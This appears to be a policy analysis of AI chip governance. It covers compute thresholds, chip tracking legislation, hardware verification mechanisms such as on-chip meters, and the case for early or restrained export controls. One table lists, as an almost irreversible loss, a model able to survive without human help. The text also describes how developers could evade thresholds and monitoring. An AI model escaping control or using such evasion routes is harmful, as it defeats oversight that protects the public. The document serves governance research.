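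Unnamed people told Eastland that on 3 December 2026 the Chip Security, AI Overwatch and MATCH Acts cleared what seems to have been the last obstacle to joining the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the package. Although Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, lawyers warned in Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) that this one faced unusual uncertainty after the November elections. If the bill becomes law around the end of 2026 with the one-year deadline intact, the requirement is due by the end of 2027. It would cover chips that companies export or transfer from then on, so it would do little to find those already smuggled.

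### Losses that governments cannot reverse

Barnett describes 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard it would be to recover from each.

| Recovery | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Possible | Owners defeat the monitoring of their chips; AI companies gain too much influence; states refuse inspections; nobody punishes violations |
| Difficult | Existing chips or new production become untraceable; developers learn to train models across scattered sites; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; relations between states worsen |
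| Almost impossible | Algorithms keep improving; new kinds of AI need far less computing; someone develops or releases a dangerous model, or one that can survive without human help |

These ratings are one researcher's judgement, but the reasoning is clear. A government's position on inspections can be reversed, unlike the discovery of a better algorithm.

Algorithmic progress matters because many proposals depend on compute thresholds, with rules that apply once training a model takes more than a set number of operations. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, imposes extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. In the agreement Barnett considers, governments would prohibit training above a threshold and move every large cluster of chips into a monitored data centre. This works only while dangerous models need large clusters. He cites estimates that the compute needed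 to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

Suppose a dangerous model would take 100,000 chips to train today, and inspectors could miss a cluster of 100. Someone could train the model unnoticed once it needed a thousandth as many chips:

years until then = log(1,000) / log(yearly improvement)

Better chips shorten this time because each one does more of the computation. The last two columns use the rates of chip progress assumed earlier, a factor of 1.4 a year without faster design and 1.7 a year with it.

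| Yearly fall in computing needed | Chips stay the same | Chips improve 1.4 times a year | Chips improve 1.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6.3 years | 4.8 years | 4.2 years |
| 60 times | 1.7 years | 1.6 years | 1.5 years |

Faster chip design therefore takes about seven months off the time available if algorithms improve slowly, and less than one month if they improve quickly. Uncertainty about how quickly algorithms will improve affects the estimate much more. The calculation assumes that training time stays the same and 100 chips have enough memory, so the true times could be longer.

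Developers can also stay under a threshold deliberately. Ansari describes how a company could train a large model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller one that falls below the threshold. A company can also make a model more capable after training by giving it more computing time per question.

Barnett concludes that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require limits on some AI research as well as on chips. Controls on computing could still slow that research, since researchers need chips to test new algorithms.

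### Could rival governments check an agreement?

If the United States and China agreed to limit training, each would want evidence that the other was complying. Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms for hardware-level governance and found that the ones most useful for a treaty were the least ready.

| Method | What it could establish | Readiness, according to Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Which chips are in a declared building | Usable now |
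| Monitoring of electricity use | Where large clusters may be | Usable now, but imprecise |
| Location checks by software | That a chip is near its stated location | Near term |
| On-chip meter | How many operations a chip has done | Needs research |
| Proof of training | How a developer produced a model | Needs research |
| Joint approval of training | That no large training run starts without every party's consent | Speculative |

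A meter would need very little silicon. One proposal spreads 10,000 small security circuits over a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the H100's total. The meter would be hard to secure, because the chip's owner can take the chip apart in a laboratory.

Ansari argues that a meter doesn't have to be tamper-proof if tampering leaves traces inspectors can find. The International Atomic Energy Agency relies on a similar principle when it monitors nuclear material. Even a government could hardly alter thousands of chips one at a time, but it could have a hidden flaw built into all of them at the factory. The United States would therefore have good reason to distrust meters in chips made by SMIC, as China would with American designs. The two sides would probably need to inspect each other's factories or open up sample chips.

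Software can identify AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic, and in one set of tests it was right 95 percent of the time. But those data centres were cooperating, and researchers have not systematically tested the method on developers who disguise their work. Developers could also divide a job between providers. The language model BLOOM took 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train, which a developer could in theory report as 58 separate jobs of 10²² each.

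Politics may be a bigger obstacle than engineering. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite deep distrust. If nobody trusted the meters, governments could switch off their chips and let foreign inspectors confirm it, but they would also lose the everyday benefits of AI.

### Act early or hold back?

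Barnett's best argument for acting early is that acting unnecessarily would do far less harm than waiting too long. If governments begin tracking chips and the danger turns out to be small, they will have spent some money and annoyed some customers. If they wait and the danger is real, millions of untraceable chips may already exist, and nobody knows how many would be too many. On-chip meters would also take years to develop and spread. If governments wait for clear evidence of danger, chip production could by then be too dispersed for them to insist on the meters.

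The best argument for using export controls sparingly is that they can destroy the advantage they depend on. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as munitions. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He sees the same thing happening with AI chips, since Huawei shipped 572,000 in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model that supports a milder version of this argument. In the model, very strict controls speed up a rival's innovation and very loose ones allow constant evasion.

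The satellite comparison is useful, but it leaves out Huawei's shortage of HBM. A Chinese company that is refused an H200 may order from Huawei instead. Because of the shortage, the controls will add more to Huawei's orders and profits than to its output until about 2028. Those profits could pay for much faster growth once memory is easier to get, so the case for holding back on controls is stronger for the 2030s.

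The argument for restraint is also weaker against tracking than against bans, because a lawful buyer still gets the chip. It still has some force, though, because Chinese regulators have asked Nvidia whether location features could give the United States a back door, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, and buyers elsewhere may share that worry. Governments can at least fund research on meters and inspection methods now, since a laboratory prototype gives no customer a reason to switch to Huawei.
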